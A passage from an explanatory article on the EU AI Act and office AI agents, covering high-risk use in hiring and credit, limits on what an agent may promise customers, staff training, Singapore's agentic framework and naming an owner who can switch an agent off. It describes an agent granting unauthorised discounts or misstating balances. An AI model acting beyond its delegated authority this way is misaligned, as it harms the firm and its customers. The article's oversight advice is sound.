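| Assess whether a private individual is creditworthy | Yes |
| Assess whether Harlow Ltd is creditworthy | No, because the rule protects individuals |

The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks within the listed areas, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that sorts applicants by their likely performance would therefore still count as high-risk.

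A single request can put a general office agent in this class. A manager with 200 applications might ask Cowork to pick the best ten, although Microsoft warns users in its card to avoid uses that could affect someone's access to employment. Under the Act, an employer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. The original supplier normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Microsoft's warning might meet that condition, and the employer would then have to produce the product's technical documentation with no right to Microsoft's help.

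### What employers can do

An employer can write down what the agent may promise. For the invoice job, one page would be enough: the agent may state the amount and due date, only the finance director may approve a discount or extra time, and nobody may use the agent to change bank details. The employer should also build these limits into the software where it can.

An internal rule doesn't bind Harlow, which has never seen it. The firm could tell customers in its terms and reminders that only the finance director can agree to a discount, and always in a separate letter. This should make it harder for a customer to claim that the agent appeared to have authority. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably protect the firm less, given how the Hamm court treated that argument. Hinojosa thinks such disclaimers shouldn't protect a business at all.

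Training should use the firm's own work. The clerk could review forty old reminders, three of them altered (one with a discount, one with a wrong balance and one with an unfamiliar recipient), and then practise cancelling a task. Microsoft recommends starting with a pilot group and using its feedback to find where people need more training. *Helping citizens understand AI*, from data.europa.eu, describes an EU repository of AI literacy practices from other organisations, and the 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to publish practical examples.

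Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deploying it, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and train the people who use it. The framework is voluntary, but a small firm anywhere could use it as a checklist.

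Staff also need a way to report errors without punishment. A clerk who notices a mistaken discount an hour after sending it can still help the firm withdraw the offer, but may stay quiet for fear of a disciplinary warning. The firm could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, including approving a prompt without reading it, and still act against anyone who deliberately gets round the limits.

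Each agent should have a named owner who reviews its limits, receives the error reports and can switch it off. Goryachev suggests that a company that can't name this person should choose one before its next incident. The owner should have the competence, training and authority that the AI Act requires of people who oversee high-risk systems, even where the law doesn't require it. In a firm of twelve, that person may be the finance director. If the clerk gets the job, the same person will set the limits, approve the emails and investigate the mistakes.
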